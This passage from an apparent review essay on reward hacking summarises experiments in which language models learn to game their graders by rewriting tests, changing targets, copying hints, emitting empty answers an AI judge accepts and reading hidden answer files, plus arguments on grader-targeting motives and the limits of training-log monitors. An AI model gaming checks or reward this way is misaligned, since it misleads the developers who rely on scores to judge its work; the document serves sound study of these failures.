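Exploitation did grow in an experiment where one trick worked on every task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the answer labels the puzzle's trains correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains.

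A second checker closes the loophole by renaming all the trains and cars before it tests the rule, so a list of the old names fails while a rule about red cars still works.

A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained once with each checker, for about 500 steps, and both scores were tracked throughout. With the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the renaming checker set the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

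A developer who stopped the first run at step 200 would have seen no sign of trouble. That is one reason to be careful with the flat lines in Zhang's experiment, although Zhang's longest runs went well past step 250. The more important difference is probably that a list of names is an acceptable answer to every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same habit. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for why studies of exploitation disagree, but they haven't tested it on these models.

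Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to models already trained by other developers. OLMo-3 32B never listed the trains. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning under the same set-up, did so 13 times. Older GPT models and other models without this kind of training never did. The comparison between GPT models is weaker evidence, because OpenAI does not publish its training methods and the models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled experiment had only one run per checker, so the exact step at which the scores separated may not mean much.

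### Habits inherited from earlier training

A policy doesn't have to find a trigger during reinforcement learning if it has already seen examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task to study this. The model must combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target. It can rewrite either of two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or editing the test so that everything passes.

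Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same loopholes were open to them.

Next, the researchers trained models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. As is common, they kept only solutions that passed the test. This filter can't remove solutions that passed by rewriting the test, which made up about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200).

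After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the test, and they came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their responses during training. In a final evaluation that always took the most likely wording, Qwen2.5-7B cheated 96.3% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size and had the same preparation, hardly cheated.

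The examples also affected which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to match a formula it could already compute. Changing the target is close to ordinary work on the puzzle, which may be why a model could find this exploit without examples.

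To test the role of the cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues prepared three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The models with 5% were the slowest to start cheating. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and all three versions eventually cheated about 80% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, it also affected the final cheating rate, which was about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 45% to 52% with the higher shares.

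The Llama-3.2-3B result is striking because the same model had cheated less than 20% of the time after the larger set. That set contained nearly twice as many cheating examples as the 5% set, but spread among far more honest ones. The share of bad examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for models this small. (The two sets also differ in total size, so this comparison is less clean than the one among the three smaller sets.)

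*Right in the Right Way* (2026), from a second research group, reports a similar outcome on the same task. Cheating appeared in 10% of the demonstrations, and a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the test result quickly learned to exploit it.

These findings fit Zhang's idea of selection, though the outcome was very different. In both cases, reinforcement learning amplified something that earlier training had made possible. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, so the policy can keep doing it until it does almost nothing else. An exploit that is rare after earlier training can therefore still become the dominant behavior.

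### When discovery happens

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how long a policy takes to discover a feature that earns extra reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge that scored its responses against written criteria, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature: particular words, phrases of good wishes, praise of the response itself, or a strict layout. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health tasks.

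They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
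|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Strict layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Good wishes | Instructions | not given | not observed |
| Strict layout | Health | not given | not observed |

The policy found a feature sooner if it tended to occur in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real criteria then makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise tended to occur in poor responses, so training on the real criteria would discourage it. The conditional advantage plays a similar role in the decimal-sum experiment. Six runs are too few to establish this explanation, though, and the two lowest odds ratios both come from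 self-praise, which might spread slowly for some other reason.

The researchers suspect that the two features in the bottom rows were too rare for the policy to find in the time available. For example, the policy exploited good wishes within 68 steps when it was giving health advice, where they sound natural, but never when it was following general instructions, even though the bonus was the same.

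Finding a feature did not guarantee that the policy would spread it. In five of the six exploited cases, the feature became at least 40% more common over the 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was the strict layout, which the untrained Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 gave similar results. The policy discovered the layout earlier with larger bonuses, but the layout's share of high-scoring responses always took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the layout. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, since it cancels much of the effect of a larger bonus.

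### The part played by chance

Even when the model, grader and tasks are fixed, the outcome can depend on the random seed. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a policy against an AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, using ten seeds on each of two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K. Five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K collapsed into responses that the judge wrongly accepted. No run collapsed after the researchers had trained the judge to resist this kind of error.

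According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the collapsed runs on MATH ended in empty responses, and the habit set in within about 170 steps. Early luck could easily explain why some runs collapsed and others didn't. If an empty response happens to come up in a group where everything else fails, it gets a large advantage, which makes empty responses more likely to come up again. In another run, the policy may get good at the problems before this happens.

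A single clean run is therefore poor evidence that an error is safe. If a set-up collapses half the time, three runs will all look fine one time in eight. If it collapses 30% of the time, three runs will all look fine about a third of the time, and nine runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Ten clean runs, as with the improved judge, are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to about 26%. The results for the two features that Qwen3-4B never exploited seem to come from one run each, so luck may have contributed as well as the features' rarity.

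### Learnability depends on the pairing

Inspecting the grader alone isn't enough to tell whether an error is learnable. The same preference for good wishes was learnable on one set of tasks but apparently not on another. After training on the same cheating examples, a Qwen model rewrote nearly every test, but a Llama model of similar size was almost unaffected. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. That definition rightly includes the policy, but "often enough" also depends on the tasks, the learning rate and the length of the run.

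Learnability can also change as a policy becomes more capable. A stronger model could more reliably produce a layout that Qwen3-4B managed only two-thirds of the time, and so learn more quickly to exploit a grader's preference for that layout. More reasoning can have a similar effect. In the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini never listed the trains at its lowest reasoning setting, but did so 32 times in 1,000 at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the highest. It also found far more genuine rules at the higher settings.

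Greater capability can also make a model less likely to take a shortcut, because the model can find the real rule instead. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, took the shortcut of listing the trains on 368 of the 1,000 puzzles, while GPT-5 did so on only 4.

The discovery arithmetic assumes that a policy finds triggers by chance, at a rate set by its initial behavior. A model that can infer what its grader probably checks might produce a trigger on purpose, without ever having been rewarded for it, and the table of frequencies would be far too optimistic. For the same reason, an unchanged grader that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor. Zhang's 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned to exploit three tests per task, but that is weak evidence of what a model a hundred times larger would do with them.

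## The exploitable margin: when exploiting an error outgrows solving the task

A policy that has found an exploit can still do the task honestly, and an honest attempt earns some reward even from a poor grader. Whether the exploit spreads depends on how its reward compares with the reward for an honest attempt. This comparison combines the rate, size, pattern and learnability of the grader's errors.

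### Calculating the margin

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability s. Of the answers that honest attempts produce, the grader accepts a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of the good ones and a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the bad ones. An honest attempt therefore earns the reward with probability

h = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

If every reward is 0 or 1 and the grader accepts an exploit with probability e, the exploitable margin is e − h. Exploits are also bad responses, but FPR excludes them here. If all errors were random, e would equal FPR, so a large gap between them indicates a systematic error.

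When we compare two behaviours, the average reward in the replicator equation cancels, which leaves

rate of change of log(exploit share ÷ honest share) = e − h.

The table shows how long an exploit takes to become as common as honest work if it starts at 1 for every 10,000 honest attempts, e stays at 0.95 and nothing else changes. (In one unit of time, a margin of 1 would multiply the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by about 2.7.)

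| Case | s | TPR | FPR | h | Margin | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.645 | 14 |
| More random false positives | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.445 | 0.505 | 18 |
| More skilled policy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.8575 | 0.0925 | 100 |
| Skilled policy, more false negatives | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.5725 | 0.3775 | 24 |

The grader in the second row makes more mistakes, but the exploit spreads more slowly because the extra false positives go to failed honest attempts. This is not a reason to add noise to a grader. If a fault turned 21% of all rejections into passes at random, FPR would also rise from 0.05 to 0.25. But every gap in expected reward would shrink by 21%, including the gap between a correct answer and a wrong one, so honest learning would slow down as much as the exploit.

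The last row shows that false negatives can make an exploit more competitive, even though they never reward a bad response. When the grader rejects 40% of good answers instead of 10%, a skilled policy receives much less reward for solving the task, and the exploit reaches parity about four times as fast.

The size of an error matters when accepted responses can earn more or less than one point. If the grader gave only a quarter-point for the exploit, its expected reward would be about 0.24, less than the 0.305 an honest attempt earns in the first row, so the exploit would become rarer. If the grader gave 10 points for an exploit that it accepted one time in five, the expected reward would be 2, more than any honest attempt could earn.

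Learnability sets the starting ratio. In the first case, an exploit needs about 21 time units if it starts at 1 in a million, compared with 14 if it starts at 1 in 10,000. Learnability also affects e, since a policy may be bad at an exploit when it first tries it.

Setting e equal to h gives the level of honest success at which the margin disappears:

s = (e − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

With the numbers in the first row, this comes to 1.06, so the margin would remain even at an honest success rate of 100%. If the grader accepted the exploit only 80% of the time, the margin would close at an honest success rate of 88%.

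The Qwen policy trained by Egashira and colleagues collapsed when "python" always earned the reward, but not when it earned the reward only 80% or 50% of the time. The trigger's frequency and conditional advantage could not explain this difference, but the exploitable margin helps explain it. Without errors, the same model learned to solve 85.6% of the sums. Even against that success rate, an exploit that always earns the reward keeps a margin of at least 0.14. An exploit rewarded 80% of the time loses its margin once honest attempts succeed more often than that, and one rewarded half the time loses it much sooner. The fit is encouraging, but the explanation came after the results, and nobody measured how often honest attempts succeeded at each point in those runs.

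The margin on some tasks can be much larger than the average. An honest success rate of 95% could mean that the policy solves every task 95% of the time, or that it always solves 95% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With the grader from the third row, the average margin is 0.0925 in both cases. In the second case, the margin is 0.05 on the tasks that the policy can solve and 0.90 on the others. If the policy can tell the hard tasks from the others, it can learn to exploit only the hard ones, and parity on those tasks takes about 10 time units instead of 100.

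### The race with improving skill

So far s has stayed fixed, but honest work usually improves during training. We can model this by treating correct honest answers, wrong honest answers and exploits as three behaviours that earn 0.90, 0.05 and 0.95. Under the replicator equation, the honest success rate then rises from 30% to 95% in about 4.5 time units. The exploit still earns slightly more than a correct answer, but it now takes about 160 time units to reach parity instead of 14.

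If the grader accepts the exploit only 80% of the time, honest work overtakes it. The ratio of exploits to honest work rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, then falls permanently. If the grader instead accepts the exploit 95% of the time and the policy's honest success rate can't exceed 70%, the margin never drops below about 0.3, and the exploit becomes as common as honest work within 30 time units. A ceiling on honest skill can therefore matter more than the policy's starting skill.

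With the softmax slowdown, which gives common behaviours a further advantage, the equation becomes

rate of change of log(exploit share ÷ honest share) = pₑ(rₑ − r̄) − pₕ(rₕ − r̄),

where pₑ and pₕ are the two shares, rₑ and rₕ their rewards, and r̄ the average reward. The research group Geodesic uses this rule in a forum post, Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, with an honest reward of 0.8, an exploit that earns 1, and failures that earn nothing.

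Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8, the exploit earns 1 and failure earns 0. If the policy works honestly 10% of the time, exploits 1% of the time and fails otherwise, the average reward is 0.09. The push on the exploit is then 0.01 × 0.91, or about 0.009, while the push on honest work is 0.10 × 0.71, or 0.071. The exploit therefore loses ground to honest work despite its higher reward. Once failures have disappeared, the average reward is just above 0.8, so honest work earns slightly less than average and the exploit starts to gain.

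How long that takes depends heavily on how rare the exploit has become. From a share of 1%, it needs about 270 time units to reach half of all responses, and from 0.1% about 2,500, compared with 23 and 35 under the plain replicator equation. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation softens this.)

In this model, training with exact gradients always ends at the behaviour with the highest reward, so a rare exploit that earns the most reward fails to take over only if training stops too soon. Geodesic also simulated training with small batches of sampled responses, as in practice. Runs from the same starting point then ended with quite different behaviour, and some starting points that were safe in the exact calculation sometimes led to the exploit because it was sampled early by chance. The model has a single task and a handful of behaviours. Geodesic offers it as a guide to intuition and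 does not claim that language models behave this way.

### When honest reward is scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied the competition between exploiting an error and solving the task while training two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The set-up had a deliberate weakness, not mentioned in any prompt, that let a policy collect the full reward without solving the problem. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 responses per step.

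Each model went through three phases in all five of its runs. For about the first 10 steps, the models often tried to exploit the weakness but mostly failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, but rarely succeeded because the problems were so hard. After that, they went back to exploiting the weakness and found a way that worked. By the end, Phi was exploiting it in 99.9% of its test responses and Llama in 78.9%.

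The margin changed because e changed. A failed exploit earns almost nothing, so honest work was at least competitive in the first phase. Later the exploit became reliable while honest success stayed low. When Wu and Tang trained the same models without the weakness, Phi solved only 15.2% of test problems and Llama 6.8%. An exploit that nearly always succeeds therefore has a margin over honest work of roughly 0.85 to 0.93 of the reward for passing the tests. Models trained with the weakness also lost most of their honest ability, and solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems when the weakness was closed for testing.

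Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the exploit because they rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly. In the first of two tests, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi never returned to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still did.

The second test capped the number of correct responses that could influence each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to the exploit.

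The two tests change different parts of the calculation. Easier problems raise h directly. The limit keeps the reward for each correct answer the same but reduces the combined influence of honest successes, so it tests the race more than the margin. Phi's behaviour on the easier problems suggests that a positive margin isn't enough for an exploit to take hold within a fixed budget. A model of its size almost certainly failed some of those problems, so a working exploit would still have earned more reward on average, but none took hold in 200 steps.

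Newer models also exploited the weakness when it was open. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, did so in 79.0% and 75.2% of responses.

Wu and Tang also tried to reduce the reward for the exploit. They used pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked shortcut-taking. They then cut the reward of responses in which that pattern was unusually strong. In the better of two versions, Phi's exploitation rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its honest success rate rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The remaining exploitation rate is still high, and the results cover one exploit in one kind of task.

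Trained models also exploit more when a task is hard for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on three puzzle games with planted weaknesses, at five levels of difficulty. Each model played each game ten times at each level. Exploitation rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, and it fell when the exploit took more effort.

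Telling the models that they would be punished or replaced if they lost made little difference, and two of them exploited the games less when told this. The chance of honest success therefore seems to explain the exploiting better than the stakes do. However, Roth and colleagues did not train the models, so their results show how existing habits respond to difficulty, not how those habits arose.

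Scarce honest success also doesn't explain why some models exploit errors more than others; their earlier training mattered more. In a wider comparison of 12 models, one exploitable weakness was a hidden file containing the answer. GPT-5.4-mini won only 34% of the games in which it exploited nothing, the lowest rate, but never read the file. OpenAI's o3 won 74% of such games, the highest rate, but read the file in 29.1% of its runs.

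A model may internally track how likely it is to succeed. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measures a signal inside language models that corresponds to a task going badly. In a Qwen model, the signal rose before the model cheated on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. It also rose before cheating on solvable problems, and was higher in runs that cheated than in runs that did not, although only five runs cheated. In a Gemma model, the signal rose less on the impossible tasks, and the model solved the solvable ones without ever using the available cheat.

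### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

The replicator equation treats behaviours as separate, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-type equation that accounts for these shared parameters. A response's growth rate is a sum over all the responses sampled in training, each weighted by its advantage, its probability and how strongly an update on it affects the response in question. An exploit can therefore become more or less likely because of rewards given to other responses.

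Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when exploiting an error outgrows solving the task. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Responses fall into three groups: correct ones (G), accepted errors, or "hacks" (H), and rejected ones (N). Correct responses and hacks both earn 1, so the reward favours neither.

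Let p be the share of all responses that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are errors. For each group, let u be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The ratio of accepted errors to correct responses then changes as follows:

rate of change of log(H ÷ G) = p(1 − p) × [(u_H − u_G)·(u_G − u_N) + q‖u_H − u_G‖²].

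The first term in the square brackets is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. Training moves the policy away from rejected responses and toward correct ones. The term is positive if this movement also favours accepted errors over correct responses, and negative if it does the reverse.

The second term is *hack bias*. The accepted errors that a policy already produces pull the update toward themselves, in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This term is never negative and grows as errors become more common, which can start a feedback loop.

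Accepted errors gain on correct responses exactly when the two terms add up to more than zero. Correct responses can still become more common overall if acceptance rises fast enough. Suppose acceptance goes from 50% to 80% while the errors' share of accepted responses goes from 10% to 30%. Correct responses rise from 45% to 56% of the total. If acceptance then reaches 90% and the errors' share 45%, correct responses fall to 49.5%. Moya and colleagues prove that performance falls while reward rises whenever the loss from the growing share of errors exceeds the gain from growing acceptance, which in symbols is

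p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The experiment testing this condition used an artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, small enough to calculate every gradient exactly. Acceptance always started at two-thirds. The experiment varied the starting share of errors and, separately, the leakage, by changing the features of the rejected responses.

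| Errors among accepted responses at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rise |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rise, then fall |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fall |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rise briefly, then fall |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rise |

The three cases that start with 30% errors have the same exploitable margin. If we count rejected responses as failed honest attempts, honest work succeeds 58% of the time in each, and the margin is 0.42. The outcomes differ because the failed attempts have different features. So the rewards for the exploit and the honest attempt aren't always enough to predict which will grow. The outcome also depends on which of them the policy moves toward as it learns to avoid its failures.

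In the simplest case, with one possible response in each group and a separate parameter for each response, the formula reduces to (1 − p) times the share of accepted errors minus the share of correct responses. Accepted errors then outgrow correct answers only if they are already more common, which matches what Barzdukas and colleagues proved for ties and what Rad and colleagues find under GRPO. With many responses and shared parameters, accepted errors can outgrow correct answers even when they are less common, as in the second and fourth rows of the table.

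### A language model that learned the wrong half of a task

Moya and colleagues then trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer. The grader checked only the last two digits. The prompt also included a hint with the last two digits correct and at least one mistake in the first ten. The model could therefore earn the reward by copying the hint, without solving the task.

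Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copies of the hint, and 40% answers that the grader would reject. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses per round. The results are averages over five runs, measured on new problems.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the grader accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% |
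| Errors among accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs showed the same pattern. With a different mixture of examples, acceptance similarly rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

This took only 320 responses. At the start, 30.5% of responses were correct and another 30.5% were rejected, so honest attempts succeeded about half the time and the margin was about 0.5. But the model already copied the hint in 39.1% of responses, more often than it solved the problem, because its examples had taught it to. The experiment shows that training can nearly eliminate correct answers even when the grader gives every one of them full reward, but it doesn't show that an initially rare exploit can overtake them.

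### What a training record can't reveal

A developer who watched only the reward during that run would have seen a success. Moya and colleagues prove that looking at more of the training data would not, in general, have helped, even if the developer had every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's parameters and gradients.

The proof compares two possibilities for the same training run, one in which every response the grader accepts is correct and one in which some accepted responses are wrong. Training uses only the grader's rewards. If both versions start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, they produce the same responses, rewards and updates, so their records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise the alarm in both cases or in neither, which makes its chance of detecting errors equal to its chance of a false alarm.

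A monitor that sees only the record can't determine which accepted responses are wrong, even if it knows that some are. However the accepted responses are divided into correct and wrong, the record also fits the division with the labels swapped, so any label the monitor gives a response is mistaken under one of the two. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee to reduce errors without reducing correct responses, because an update that does this under one labelling does the reverse under the other. This limit applies to a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

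The proof rules out a guarantee, and it allows for every possible division of the accepted responses into correct and incorrect ones. In practice, a person who knows what a median is can open an accepted program, see a table of stored answers and use that knowledge, which isn't in the record, to recognise that the program is wrong.

This also limits what anyone can learn from logs about the exploitable margin. Both e and h are acceptance rates, which logs contain, but calculating them separately requires knowing which responses are exploits.

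### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues therefore audit some of the accepted responses to find out whether each one is really correct. They use the audits to estimate which direction of change in the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more common, and they subtract a step in that direction from the ordinary update.

The trouble is that correct responses depend on the same parameters, so this step may make them rarer too. To prevent that, they remove the part of the correction that lies along the direction of rising reward. If g is the gradient of the reward and ∇p_H is the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, the corrected update is

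g − λ × (the part of ∇p_H at right angles to g),

where λ is the strength of the correction. For small steps, acceptance then keeps growing as fast as it did without the correction. The grader accepts all correct responses, so whatever the correction takes from the errors it adds to the correct responses. They call this *projected audit correction*, and prove that it makes errors rarer and correct responses more common as long as it is strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward toward the errors.

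On the digit task, they tried the correction with and without the projection.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audits, no projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Audits with projection | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audits, no projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Audits with projection | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

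Nearly all of the difference came from the audits. Projection helped early, with 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it, but gave no advantage by the end. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses (about 72 audits per run) worked almost as well as auditing all of them (about 293).

These conditions are favourable because the audits were never wrong and every accepted response had the same chance of being audited. Auditing a response also takes almost no effort on the digit task, whereas checking a long program or an essay can take a lot. If an auditor missed the same errors as the grader, the audits would reveal no errors for the correction to use. And if the grader also rejects some correct responses, the proof no longer guarantees that correct responses become more common overall.

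### Testing the word "only"

Several cases suggest that errors can push a policy toward satisfying its grader instead of solving the task, even when exploiting them earns no more reward than solving it.

An exploit with zero margin, meaning that it earns exactly as much as honest work, can still take over by chance. In Geodesic's simulations, two behaviours started out equally common and earned equal rewards. Whichever one the policy happened to sample more often at first received more reinforcement, became more common and tended to take over. Across many runs, this effect favours neither the exploit nor honest work, but a developer who trains only one model may still end up with the exploit.

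The margin is also zero when the reward is saturated, because e and h are both 1 if a grader accepts everything. Moya and colleagues point out that the gradient is then zero as well, however many of the responses are wrong. Training therefore neither reinforces exploits nor improves the policy. The 10% tolerance in the decimal-sum experiment had nearly this effect.

When the main reward is saturated, very small reward differences can determine what training reinforces. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.01 points from long responses to save computing, and all eight responses in a group pass. If seven are long and one is short, the short one gets as large an advantage as the only correct answer in a group of failures would. A careless answer that is slightly shorter than a careful one can then be reinforced just as strongly. This case is consistent with the claim, because the careless answer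 does earn 0.01 points more.

Exploits that take less effort are harder to account for with the margin. Wu and Tang describe their exploit as a way to get the same reward with less effort, yet their reward had no term for effort. The value of s partly reflects effort, because a long and difficult solution offers more chances to go wrong. A limit on response length has a similar effect, because it cuts off long solutions before they can earn any reward. Both effects lower the expected reward of honest work, so the margin already includes them.

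The margin also leaves out the effect of response length. The original version of GRPO divides each response's update by its length, a step that Gupta and Joshi note the Dr. GRPO variant drops. If a 50-token exploit and a 500-token solution earn the same reward in the same group, each token of the exploit gets ten times the weight, so training can favour the exploit even though the rewards are equal. The claim that training favours an exploit only when it "pays more" is therefore true only if "pays more" covers everything in the training method that strengthens one response more than another.

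Grader errors can also do harm when the policy doesn't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected correct answers. The policy learned more slowly at first and ended with a score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers repaired those mistakes. In another study, Llama-3.2-3B trained on mathematics with artificial grading errors, and its score on a separate set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Harm can therefore occur without a positive margin, so a developer who finds no exploitable error still has reason to fix the grader.

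Finally, the experiments by Soubki and colleagues show that a behaviour can spread because it tends to accompany correct work, even if the grader makes no errors for it to exploit.

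## From exploiting a flaw to targeting the grader

Storing the answers to worked examples exploits one kind of flaw. To target the grader, the policy needs a more general habit of working out what each grader will reward.

A large exploitable margin on one kind of task reinforces the trick that works there but does little to reinforce the general habit of looking for flaws in the grader. Suppose training covers many kinds of task, and honest attempts earn 0.30 on all of them. Some graders have flaws, each different and each affecting 2% of tasks. A policy that knows the trick for a flaw always gets the reward on the affected tasks, while a policy with the general habit has to work out the flaw afresh and succeeds 80% of the time. On tasks without a flaw, the policy with the habit wastes some effort thinking about the grader, which lowers its reward to 0.28.

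| Number of different flaws | Honest work only | Honest work plus a separate trick for each flaw | Working out what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

With one flaw, the general habit of targeting the grader earns less reward than honest work. The two earn the same when flaws affect about 4% of tasks. A full set of tricks, one for each flaw, always earns more than the general habit, but the habit is easier to learn when there are many flaws. To learn the full set for twenty flaws, the policy must find twenty separate tricks by chance, each of which works on only 2% of tasks. The general habit is reinforced every time it succeeds on any flaw, and it also works on flaws the policy has never encountered.

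Most of the experiments described so far planted one flaw at a time, or a few that worked on every task. They are good evidence about whether a model learns to exploit a particular flaw, but much weaker evidence about whether it learns a general habit of targeting the grader.

### What reward selects for

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that evaluators' errors would favour models that do whatever scores well. Her essay, *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, describes a hypothetical company that trains one model on a very wide range of tasks, with people scoring its work. The scorers have biases and blind spots, so they might, for example, prefer a flattering report to an accurate one. An honest model loses reward each time this happens. A model that understands its training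 and does whatever will score well earns as much as the honest model when the scorers are right, and more when they are wrong. Cotra called this "playing the training game". Correcting the scorers' mistakes one at a time might not help much, because the model can learn which mistakes remain.

The argument compares finished policies, but training doesn't choose from a list of them. Alexander Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also from 2022, makes the best case against drawing Cotra's conclusion too quickly. Turner points out that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens something like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera image, grab it". The robot can become very good at this without representing reward, let alone wanting it. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme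 case, in which a policy could in principle memorise a table of good actions for every training task.

But Turner's argument shows only that reward need not become a goal. Language models have read about test suites and reinforcement learning before this training begins, so they can already think about what the tests will check. If such a thought leads to a rewarded answer, the update can strengthen it in the way Turner describes. *Physics of RL* also reports that reasoning about reward has appeared in real training runs without researchers planting it.

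The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has tried to combine both ideas in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In this account, a cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. The outcome also depends on a prior, meaning how likely the model was to have the pattern to begin with. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Both Turner's rubbish-grabbing rule and a plan to satisfy a grader fit that definition.

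Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward is a plausible result of this process because it is a simple goal and requires no extra reasoning. A schemer seeks reward to protect some other long-term goal, so it must also work out why reward serves that goal. Related goals share the advantage. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the example of an AI that wants each action reinforced, whereas a classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the whole episode. The post describes itself as speculation, much of which might be wrong.

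A weakness of this account is that selection acts on behaviour, so two motives that lead to the same responses get the same rewards. Which one training produces then depends on the prior. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that reward can only evaluate the motives a policy tries out. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, adds that a highly rewarded action reinforces whichever motive led to it. A model might exploit a test because it wants reward or because it thinks its instructions allow this, and the same grade would strengthen a different motive in each case. Redwood's account implies that a grader-targeting policy would do well, but we can't tell how likely training is to produce one without measuring which motives are present at the start.

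### Why varied tasks could favour thinking about the grader

*Physics of RL* models the competition mathematically. It sorts responses into those in which the policy reasons about the grader and those in which it works directly on the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the approach the policy uses more gets more practice. Which approach wins depends on three quantities.

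- The *skill gap* is the success rate with reasoning about the grader minus the success rate without it.
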